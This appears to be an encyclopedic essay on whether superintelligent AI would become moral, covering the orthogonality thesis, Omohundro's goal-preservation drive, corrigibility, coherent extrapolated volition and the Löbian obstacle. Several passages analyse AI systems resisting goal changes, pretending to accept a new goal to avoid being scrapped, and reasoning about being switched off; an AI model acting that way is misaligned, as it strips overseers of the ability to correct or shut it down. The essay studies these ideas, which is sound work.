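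Someone can find each premise fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because all three have to be true. Suppose realism is 60% likely, discovery is 70% likely if realism is true, and motivation is 50% likely if both are. The whole argument then has a 21% chance of being sound. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 35% accepted or leaned towards even the ordinary form of internalism.

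### Kant and Hume

Immanuel Kant is the best-known defender of the view that a fully rational agent would be fully moral. He thought some values are more rational than others. One of his tests is whether you could want everyone to act on the same principle as you. A borrower who promises to repay money, knowing he won't, fails this test. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so his plan depends on other people following a rule that he breaks. Kant thought the borrower had made a mistake in reasoning that a better reasoner would not make.

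Chalmers says that if Kant is right that rationality brings morality, and if intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion should also produce a "morality explosion". But he sees several gaps in this argument. An agent might become more intelligent without becoming more rational. Kant may also have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case getting better at physics or planning need not increase it. And greater intelligence might change an agent's values in a direction unrelated to morality.

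David Hume held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but that reason alone cannot make them want anything. If I learn that a cake contains peanuts, I will put it down only if I also want to avoid an allergic reaction. Likewise, if I have no relevant desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be decent, I can agree that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Hume also denied that people can tell right from wrong by reason alone, but his theory of desire defeats the motivation premise even if he was wrong about that.

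Chalmers leans towards Hume's view without being certain. He points out that discussions of AI usually assume a Humean design, with goals in one part of the machine and reasoning in another. Such machines are possible, but he doubts that every AI must work that way, and he is not sure that people do. He adds that if Kant is right and reasoning can overturn an agent's values, the people who build the first machines will find it harder to determine what later ones value.

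### Reasoning past the starting point

Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. A child who demands an equal slice of cake because equal shares are fair has accepted a standard that her brother can later use against her. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that, from an impartial standpoint, one individual's good matters no more than another's.

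De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the principle that distant strangers deserve equal concern to answer an argument from evolution. The philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped our values to help our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched independent moral truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this about many values, such as special concern for one's own family. But they think people who accept the principle of equal concern probably reached it by reasoning, because natural selection would be unlikely to favour it.

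That reply is good but limited. Other explanations are possible. For example, impartial concern may be a by-product of a habit of arguing consistently, which may have helped our ancestors win disputes. The reply also explains how an agent could discover the impartial standpoint better than it explains why the agent would act on it. Sidgwick himself could not see how to prove that a person must give up the distinction between himself and others when deciding what to aim for. A clever egoist might understand the impartial standpoint and still not live by it.

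Philosophers have argued about the same questions for more than two thousand years. In 2002 the transhumanist philosopher Mark Walker suggested that the limits of the human mind may be to blame, and he proposed creating more intelligent beings who might answer the questions. His proposal makes sense if philosophers disagree because the arguments are too long or too subtle for them. It will help much less if they disagree because they start from different convictions, since more intelligent philosophers might then just defend the same positions better. Even if they agreed on the moral truth, that would not show that they would act on it.

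### What the orthogonality thesis claims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the most influential modern statement of Hume's side. Bostrom writes: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal". In one of his examples, a superintelligence wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

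The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than what many people mean by "reason", and he chose it because it is what matters for forecasting what a powerful agent would do.

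Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. He describes three ways this could happen:

- *Stronger desires.* The agent has some standing desire powerful enough to override whatever its moral beliefs make it want.
- *Missing beliefs.* The agent becomes extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it.
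- *Alien minds.* The agent plans and acts effectively, but nothing inside it works like a human belief or desire.

He adds that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts and everyone who fully understands them must act on them. An agent might lack a faculty needed to understand them fully and still be superb at planning, much as a colour-blind physicist can know everything about the wavelengths of light. Bostrom can therefore accept moral realism, as long as some possible agents would fail to discover the moral facts or would not be motivated by them.

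*The domain of orthogonality*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. This objection holds if intelligence beyond some level always brings moral understanding, because no agent above that level could then care only about sand. Bostrom's suggestion that an agent could lack the faculty for moral understanding answers the objection only if an agent can reach any level of intelligence without that faculty. That seems plausible if intelligence means planning skill, but less plausible if it means being better than people at every kind of thinking.

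### Whether any argument could persuade every mind

Yudkowsky, who had once expected a superintelligence to work out the right goals for itself, made another argument against the motivation premise. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he considers every mind that a trillion bits could describe. There are 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, so the claim that all these minds accept a certain argument has that many chances to be false. A machine has only its program, but Yudkowsky thinks people find such claims tempting because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that can review the program and overrule it. He says that if you removed every assumption from a mind to make it perfectly open to persuasion, you would be left with a rock.

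This argument is sound, but it applies to facts as much as to morality. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One reasoner puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another, who began with different assumptions about the barrel, puts it at 2/7, and both have followed the rules of probability correctly. So no argument about barrels would convince every possible mind either, but this doesn't make intelligence irrelevant to knowing what is in a barrel.

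We expect intelligent minds to agree about most facts because factual mistakes get in the way of almost any goal. The sand-counter will lose part of its beach if it is wrong about the tides, but its count will be just as accurate if it is wrong about whether suffering matters. This difference supports orthogonality better than the number of possible minds does, because it gives a reason why a mind might keep getting better at everything it attempts without correcting its moral mistakes.

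### Possible minds and likely minds

Bostrom claims only that superintelligences with goals other than kindness are possible, so his thesis could still be true if engineers built a thousand superintelligences and every one turned out to be kind. He notes that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very difficult in practice.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people often slide from this modest claim to much larger ones. It separates three:

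- A highly intelligent mind with almost any goal is possible.
- There is a substantial chance that the AI people actually build will have bad goals.
- Intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so an AI is almost certain to have bad goals.

According to the essay, the philosophical papers that made the thesis famous support only the first claim. In a small poll by its author, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The wording was ambiguous. In a second version, 10 of 13 people chose an answer about what is possible, so the polls mostly show that the name confuses people.

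Developers don't choose a machine's goals at random from all possible goals. The strongest claim, that intelligent machines would almost certainly have bad goals, often assumes that they do, since only a tiny fraction of possible goals are kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists reasons why intelligent machines might tend to have decent goals. Most developers want them to, and will choose designs accordingly. Builders may find it easiest to copy brains that evolved in social animals. A machine may also need some real social feeling to predict social behaviour well.

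Only the last of these would support the transhumanist claim that intelligence itself makes minds better. If machines are kind because developers prefer kind machines, the kindness comes from the developers, and a cruel developer could make an equally intelligent machine that was cruel. Bostrom's own remark that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than human values is also a claim about likelihood. It may be right, but it needs evidence about how people build machines, and showing that a sand-counting machine is possible doesn't provide that evidence.

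Defenders of reason can make the same mistake in reverse. Even if most people who thought hard about torture came to oppose it, it would not follow that every thinker must do so.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit tried to describe a preference that is irrational even though it involves no mistake about the facts. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt, that he will mind it when Tuesday comes, and that he will be the person suffering. Parfit called this preference irrational because the name of a day is no reason to choose the worse of two pains.

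If Parfit is right, Hume was wrong to think that what people ultimately want cannot be rational or irrational. Wanting to turn the world into paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, might then be irrational. Bostrom replies that someone with an irrational goal could still be intelligent. They could be brilliant at planning and prediction, the abilities that would make a machine powerful.

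Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man could plan so well. He borrows Street's example of Hortense, a woman with the same indifference. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange to be forced to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will also remember the plan and try to escape it. Petersen concludes that Hortense fails even at ordinary planning, because her goals change twice a week.

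Petersen is right about Hortense, but her trouble comes from a conflict between what she wants on different days. Street also described someone who feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it at all then. That person could plan for Tuesdays without such a conflict, as Petersen accepts. A machine that wants paperclips doesn't have one either, since it wants them every day. Hortense's case therefore suggests that good planners need goals that are consistent over time, but it doesn't show that those goals have to be worth having.

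### Petersen's argument from complex goals

Petersen thinks the need for goals to fit together can nevertheless lead a machine to ethics. He does not start from independent moral truths. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most goals are too complicated for anyone to program in full.
2. A machine with such a goal will therefore have to learn what the goal is.
3. It can do so only by looking for coherence, meaning a set of aims and beliefs that fit together.
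4. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves.
5. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between itself and the people who made it.
6. The machine will therefore try to fit its aims together with its makers' aims and eventually with everyone's, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is complicated in this sense. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they snap at a touch. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine has to leave some paper and some people who might clip it.

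The third step is Petersen's answer to what he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, it seems to have had a deeper goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that people often make a vague goal more definite by checking how well its parts fit together, without consulting any deeper goal. A couple who want a good holiday may not know what that means until they consider whether they prefer the beach or the mountains, what they can afford and how far they can walk. Petersen's own example is Scrooge, who comes to value warmth over money. Saying that Scrooge had always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it explains very little, because happiness is such a vague goal.

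This is the most persuasive part of the argument. Reasoning can clarify a goal that needs interpreting, and a machine that asked why anyone wants paperclips would probably find that people want useful ones. The last two steps are much weaker. Two things can differ even when there is no sharp line between them, as day and night do. A machine can also learn what its makers wanted without coming to want the same things, just as a man can learn exactly why his father wanted him to take over the family butcher's shop and still become a florist.

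Even a machine that takes coherence very seriously may not end up with good goals. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, has argued that an agent who acts on consistent principles is committed to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that we can imagine a Caligula who consistently wants as much suffering as possible and does not seem to contradict himself. Petersen admits that Korsgaard's view is highly controversial, and he adds his claims about machines and their makers partly to get past Gibbard's objection. But Caligula could learn that the boundaries between persons are blurred and conclude that there was more suffering for him to cause.

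Petersen also allows for an exception. If someone specified a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size, a machine built to make them would have nothing to learn about its goal, and people would still be in "serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Six steps that are each 82% likely, given the ones before, yield roughly that figure, so a reader who finds the last two much less likely should arrive at an estimate well below 30%.

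### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how others have used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. People who fear that AI could end human life often argue that superintelligent AI may come and would be beyond human control, and that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. A machine beyond human control would need *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The claim that it could have any goal, which is the orthogonality thesis, concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If they are right, the two claims together do not support the conclusion that AI could end human life.

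Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence alone would be enough to make a machine dangerous. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the board and notice, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this wider view to that of an army general, who may see that losing one battle will win the war, while a foot soldier just looks for the best way to carry out his orders. They ask why a machine capable of such thoughts would never think that killing people is bad, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

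Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about such statements but would not necessarily accept them, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept what is false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing people is always bad, and the machine will reject the claim. If "bad" means something like "adding to the pain in the world", the machine will agree that killing people is bad but won't change its behavior, because it doesn't care about pain.

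Müller and Cannon anticipated part of this answer. They say that defenders of the argument could assume that the machine has moral insight but no moral motivation, and that this assumption would need its own defence. That is fair, but people who expect moral insight to change the machine's goals also assume that insight brings motivation, and the case of the man with the wallet shows that they can't take this for granted.

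Both positions appeared when Müller and Cannon presented their paper to LessWrong readers in the discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter, who was "very much a moral realist", agreed that a superintelligence could discover many moral truths. He still thought the danger was real, because he saw no reason why a paperclip-maker would behave differently after learning that making paperclips was wrong.

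Another commenter tried to show what such indifference might be like from the inside. In the commenter's example, you live in a simulation among unconscious characters, and everyone you love is in a prison outside it, where they will be tortured forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe and cheat to help White win, and you could follow every argument against hurting the characters without being moved. The example makes single-mindedness easy to imagine, but it is less helpful for understanding motivation, because you would be acting out of love for the prisoners and would be right that the characters felt nothing.

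A third commenter offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent whose goal never changes, and it would be superintelligent if it had the unlimited computing power it needs. The reply was that AIXI cannot reflect on its goal, so it can't show what happens to agents that do. This seems right, but the example still shows that great planning ability is possible in principle without such reflection. It doesn't show that anyone would build an agent of that kind, and Müller and Cannon are more convincing about the machines people are likely to build than about all possible machines.

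A machine that reflects on whether its goal is good needs a standard for judging it. Häggström expects a paperclip-making machine to judge goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to make paperclips.

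Häggström later admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal that no reasoning will dislodge, which a follower of Kant denies. He calls the combination of realism, discovery and motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not claim to have refuted it. He concludes that the possibility that it is true should reduce people's worry about superintelligence but not remove it. If someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and gives the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true, the overall risk is still 8%.

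Even if reasoning led a superintelligence to act on the moral truth, the risk to humans might not be zero. Häggström points out that if morality required maximising pleasure, such a system might rearrange all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also allow that morality might favour human extinction, though they doubt that we should then call extinction a risk.

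### The comparison with mathematics

A moral realist can argue by analogy with mathematics that reasoning can discover moral truths. Nobody can see or touch a number, but people have worked out many truths about numbers by thinking. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to be good at mathematics, and presumably at logic and the study of minds too. It would be odd if the same general ability let it discover every kind of abstract truth except moral truth. People seem to have made moral discoveries by thinking, such as that an inherited disgust at other people's harmless habits is no reason to punish them.

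The usual reply distinguishes good procedures from good conclusions. Someone may weigh evidence carefully, avoid contradictions and consider every objection, and still reach a terrible view because they started from terrible assumptions. In mathematics, a false assumption often leads eventually to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge. Gibbard's Caligula could reason forever without encountering either. If reasoning only makes a set of beliefs more coherent, it will lead an agent to the moral truth when the agent starts close enough to it, as many people may, but it is not guaranteed to do so for an agent with arbitrary starting values.

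The realist can answer that reasoning does more than make existing beliefs consistent, and that people sometimes grasp a new truth, such as that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on a Wednesday. That may be so, but it is unclear why the ability to plan and predict would necessarily bring such insight. Even if it did, the machine would still have to care about the truths it grasped.

Reasoning might also lead different agents to a few different sets of values. Häggström reports that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested thinking of an agent's goals as changing over time and asking where they could settle. On Bostrom's view, they could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, all agents end up with the same goals. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of stable sets of values, and an agent's starting values decide which one it reaches. Some comments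 on LessWrong make a similar suggestion about people. Reflection might persuade someone who believes in equal concern for all creatures to stop eating meat, yet leave a Chinese nationalist and an American nationalist devoted to different countries, because neither became devoted to their country through argument.

### Why the dispute turns on motivation

The positions differ in which premises they reject, and several reject less than their reputation suggests:

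| Position | Realism | Discovery | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Hume | rejects, on most readings | rejects | rejects |
| Bostrom | takes no side | may fail for some minds | may fail for some minds |
| Häggström | doubts | doubts | doubts |
| The realist on LessWrong | accepts | largely accepts | rejects |
| Petersen | does not rely on it | replaces it with coherence | expects coherent goals to guide action |

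People who accept the first two premises, that there are moral truths and that a superintelligence would know them all, could still disagree about whether it would act on any of them. Petersen's argument does not assume moral realism, but it has the same difficulty at the step where a machine that has learned what other people want is supposed to start wanting it too.

A defender of Kant can say that an agent who remains unmoved hasn't really understood that its act is wrong, just as David Pearce says that a sociopath hasn't grasped his victim's pain. This makes the motivation premise true by definition, but it makes the discovery premise much harder to believe. We would need a reason to expect every highly intelligent agent to gain this deeper understanding, because a shallower kind would be enough to predict what people will do, win arguments and get its way.

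## How an agent with flawed values could choose better ones

Suppose a miser who cares only about money hears of a treatment that would make him generous. Because he measures his well-being only by money, he concludes that the treatment would not make him better off. This is an example of the moral bootstrapping problem, in which an agent with flawed values must use those values to recognise better ones, choose them and carry out the change.

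He can fail at any of these stages. He may think generous people are fools and so fail to recognise generosity as an improvement. He may admit generous people are better than he is and still not want to become one. Or he may sincerely want the treatment but haggle over the price until he misses his chance to get it.

### Why agents tend to keep their goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will appear unless designers deliberately counteract it. His reasoning, which he explained that March in a talk on the paper, runs roughly as follows:

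1. A system that can plan will notice that changing its own software affects everything it does afterwards.
2. It judges each possible change by the results it expects, and its present goals determine which results count as good.
3. A version of the system with different goals would work towards different results.
4. The system will therefore usually reject a change to its goals.

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist could talk it into wanting to burn them, it would spend its future destroying what it now loves, so it has good reason to guard against such suggestions.

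The usual human example is Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. In the version on the LessWrong page *Preference stability*, someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders. Caring about the victims is enough reason to refuse, even if he has no special attachment to his own character. A machine that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that would make it stop wanting them.

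We can put such a choice into numbers. Let goal A be making paperclips and goal B be curing patients, and suppose a machine that has goal A expects these results:

| Choice | Score by A (paperclips made) | Score by B (patients cured) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep goal A | 1,000 | 10 |
| Adopt goal B | 50 | 1,000 |

The machine compares 1,000 with 50 and keeps goal A. It can know every figure in the last column and agree that doctors would prefer the second row, but that column has no effect on its choice.

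Goal preservation is only a tendency, because different figures can reverse the decision. Suppose the owners will scrap the machine unless it adopts B, and it would make only 20 paperclips before being scrapped. Adopting B scores 50 and refusing scores 20, so the machine should accept the new goal unless it can successfully pretend to.

Omohundro lists three other exceptions. A machine's goal might refer to itself. For example, a machine whose goal is to have a stored goal of zero can satisfy it by rewriting what it has stored. A machine short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And a machine in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, so that they believe its threats. In each case the change serves the machine's present goal, and the machine never concludes that another goal is more worth having.

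Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that gives up a goal isn't being irrational about how to achieve it. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to do what her goal required.

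In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will stop wanting a blue wall and leave it unfinished. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she is preventing one.

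Which side is right seems to depend on what the agent's goal covers. Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent. Let *s* be the state of the world on day *t*. One agent scores every future day by the values V₀ that it has today, and the other scores each day by the values it will have on that day:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + ...

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + ...

Gandhi is an agent of the first kind, since he cares about future victims whether or not his future self would. An agent of the second kind has no reason to resist a change to its goals, but it has a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve. It might choose to want only that stones be hard. Agents therefore preserve their goals because they want particular things to happen in the world, and a mind could in principle lack this tendency. But people who build machines to get things done will usually want the first kind.

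The argument applies less well to humans. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that Omohundro assumes AIs will express their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It adds that he cites people who want to improve themselves as evidence, although many people don't want to. Few of us could say exactly what our values are, which may make it easier for them to change.

### One lock for good values and bad ones

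The reasoning in the table is the same whichever goal is better, so whatever preserves an agent's good values while it changes itself also preserves bad ones. A machine that starts out caring about patients will refuse to become a paperclip-maker for the same reason that the paperclip-maker refused to become a doctor.

An agent that stopped protecting its values and accepted any it came across would accept an arsonist's too. To accept improvements and reject corruption, it needs a standard for telling them apart. If it judges by its present values, almost every change will look like corruption. If it uses some other standard, we need to know where the agent gets that standard and why it cares about it.

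*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates the danger of locking in values too early with a story. An all-powerful genie says it will return in fifty years and enforce, precisely and forever, whatever consistent moral principles you give it. If you give it none, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. Philosophers have found serious objections to every moral theory so far, and fifty years may not be long enough to find a theory without them.

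In a 2008 talk to the World Transhumanist Association, *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, Omohundro argued that new technologies should preserve what most people now find precious, such as human life, love, nature and art, much as the Bill of Rights protects certain freedoms. He also praised the moral progress of the previous two centuries, noting that people generally accepted slavery at the start of that period. If slave owners in 1808 had drawn up such a list, many would have included their right to own slaves. Omohundro's list is much better, and broad enough to leave room for growth, but he too had to choose it using the values of his time.

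### Traits that survive self-improvement

Hall, who expected smarter machines to be more virtuous, asked how people could be sure that AIs would keep their good qualities after improving themselves beyond recognition. He borrowed the mathematical idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. For example, a triangle's angles stay the same when you enlarge it. He argued that designers should look for desirable traits that a self-improving AI would have no reason to discard, and build them in from the start.

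Hall's candidates are intelligence, a knowledge of economics and game theory, the ability to give trustworthy guarantees, freedom from violent emotions, and self-interest. Self-interest is a surprising choice, and Hall also lists it among the dangers. He includes it because a community can't easily influence an agent through reward or punishment unless the agent cares about its own future.

Under this plan, the first AI needs only to have the traits and understand their uses. But these traits would survive because they are useful for nearly any purpose, including bad ones. A swindler would also want to keep his knowledge of economics, and an extortionist benefits greatly from being able to guarantee his threats. Kindness is not on the list, and it's hard to see how it could be, since an agent that lacks it can usually reach its goals anyway. Other people can use the AI's self-interest to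 influence it only while they are strong enough to punish it.

Muehlhauser and Helm think Hall's optimism comes partly from the word "intelligence", which people associate with attractive qualities such as honesty and care. A machine can be good at achieving its goals without having any of these qualities.

### Treating present goals as a draft

The design in *Creating Friendly AI* is meant to make an agent want its goals corrected. In an ordinary goal system, whatever the programmer types in is the goal, mistakes included, so the machine has a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat its current goals as an imperfect approximation to something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence about what that is. Such a machine would welcome a correction because it would improve the approximation.

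He illustrates the easiest kind of correction with an imaginary planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI could therefore find out which side is safer and have cars drive on it, even if its programmers had chosen the other side.

Yudkowsky wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If someone later wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a different and better philosophy, the AI would redesign itself accordingly. He presented this as an ideal to aim for, before any compromises, and didn't claim to know how to build it.

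Some arithmetic shows why uncertainty makes an agent easier to correct. Suppose a machine thinks that either A or B is the right goal. Acting on A gains 10 if A is right and loses 30 if B is right. Asking someone who knows the answer costs 1, after which the machine gains 10 by acting on the right goal. If *p* is its confidence in A, the two policies are worth

Act on A now: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

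Ask first: 10 − 1 = 9

| Confidence in A | Act on A now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.975 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9 |

If the machine is 70% or 90% confident in A, it asks before acting, because asking serves its own goal of doing whatever is right. Above 97.5%, it acts without asking. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but a machine that is wrongly 99% sure of A will do the damage.

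An agent that gives the right values zero probability can never learn them, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The agent also needs a rule for what counts as evidence about values, which moves the bootstrapping problem from the goal to the method of learning it. If the agent takes its owner's word as final, it will learn whatever the owner wants, and if it trusts a wicked book, it will study that book more and more carefully. It also has no reason to change the rule, because judged by that rule, a different one would lead it astray.

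Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, made this point in 2003. The Singularity Institute's guidelines said that an AI should correct what was "mistaken" and judge what was "valid" or "good", but Hibbard could find no rigorous standard for any of these words. He expected rich companies and governments to define them to suit themselves, and he wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations. Yudkowsky admitted that the book was incomplete and said a finished theory would have to describe "moral systems building moral systems" using only things that physically exist, information the AI receives, and computations it can perform.

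He disagreed about the danger from selfish owners. He wrote that civilisations grow morally, and that people of his own time would almost certainly look like barbarians to later generations. An AI therefore needed the human capacity for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time". Anyone who could build such an AI could also make it represent the whole species fairly, so he saw nothing to fight over. He thought that someone who tried to make an AI serve a company's profits would not understand the subject well enough to succeed, and might destroy the world by accident.

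Hibbard had the stronger argument on one point, which is that growth has a direction and somebody has to specify it or specify how to find it. A company could define "mistaken" as "unprofitable", and its AI might then revise its principles for centuries and become steadily more devoted to profit. Yudkowsky's reply depends on a prediction that people capable of building such an AI would be too wise to want it. He also said he would trust a programmer more than an "infant" Friendly AI, so the AI's moral growth would at first depend on the programmer's judgement.

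### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI's goals should approximate what humanity would want under better conditions. The AI should work out what that is and act on it. He describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky begins with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wanted. Fred's wants are harder to identify when his values conflict. Suppose he has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, his earlier plan would horrify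 him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's *volition*, what he would want with the best understanding of himself, does not include killing Steve.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how such predictions can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. *Muddle* is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today.

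The AI should act where many people's predicted wishes agree, considering how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60%. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

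This proposal allows for moral growth without requiring today's people to know where it will lead. But it requires people to have some wish to be better than they are. Fred's case works because he already disapproves of hatred. If he were proud of his hatred, and more knowledge and thought only made him prouder, the extrapolation would preserve it. The proposal also requires different people's wishes to come closer together as they learn more, and nobody knows whether they would.

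Someone must also write the program that makes the prediction. Yudkowsky warns that a program with the right name may not do the job. For example, it could model Fred as a potted plant and interpret the waving of his leaves. His plan lets the program rewrite itself if people would wish it to, but the first version has to work out what they would wish. If that version leaves out the wishes of half of humanity, those people will have no say in whether a later version includes them.

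Applied to one person, the method resembles ordinary reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulets until a friend gives him more facts and arguments, talking at length about what revenge does to a civilisation. In a second example, better self-knowledge helps someone who wants to ban green shoes for everyone's good. They would change their mind if they saw a printout of their emotions and found mostly bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

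Philosophers call the result of thorough reflection of this kind *reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls made famous. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure. For instance, someone may believe that people must always keep their promises, but also be certain that a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should stop to save the victim of a car crash. She will probably replace her principle with one that allows exceptions, and the new principle may then lead her to change her mind about other cases.

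The method works only if the person's starting judgements are mostly sound, or at least sound where the person feels most certain. A slave owner who is surer of his right to own people than of any principle of equality will adjust the principle. Reflection can improve Fred or the shoe-hater because their values conflict, and one value can give them a reason to revise another. The miser, if he cares only about money, has no other value that could give him such a reason.

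### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Even an agent with excellent values has to pass them on. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-defined standard fixed while an AI modified itself was relatively straightforward in theory. In 2013, he and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, using a system of mathematical rules T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same policy and also uses T. The AI isn't intelligent enough to foresee all of the successor's actions, so it can't check them in advance. Instead, it has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This means using T to prove that T's own proofs are reliable.

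Löb's theorem prevents this. For any statement P,

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P.

If T could prove its own reliability for every statement, it could prove every statement, including that 2 + 2 = 5. No consistent system can do that. The AI could approve a successor that used weaker rules, because T may be strong enough to prove those rules reliable. But that successor would have to choose still weaker rules for the next one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

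The theorem applies only to agents that insist on proof that their successors will reason well. An agent could accept strong evidence instead, but it would then risk a mistake at every step. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of passing on its values correctly, and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance that the values survive a thousand generations is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

### When the reformers need reform

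The bootstrapping problem also arises for people who want to improve humans. Persson and Savulescu base their case for moral enhancement on the danger of catastrophe. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that human moral psychology is not good enough for the problems people now face. Andersson asks who would run the programme they propose in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, a 2014 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. If people write the programme's rules before anyone has had the treatment, their moral defects will affect the rules. If the treatment comes first, some institution still has to supervise it, and its members will have the same defects.

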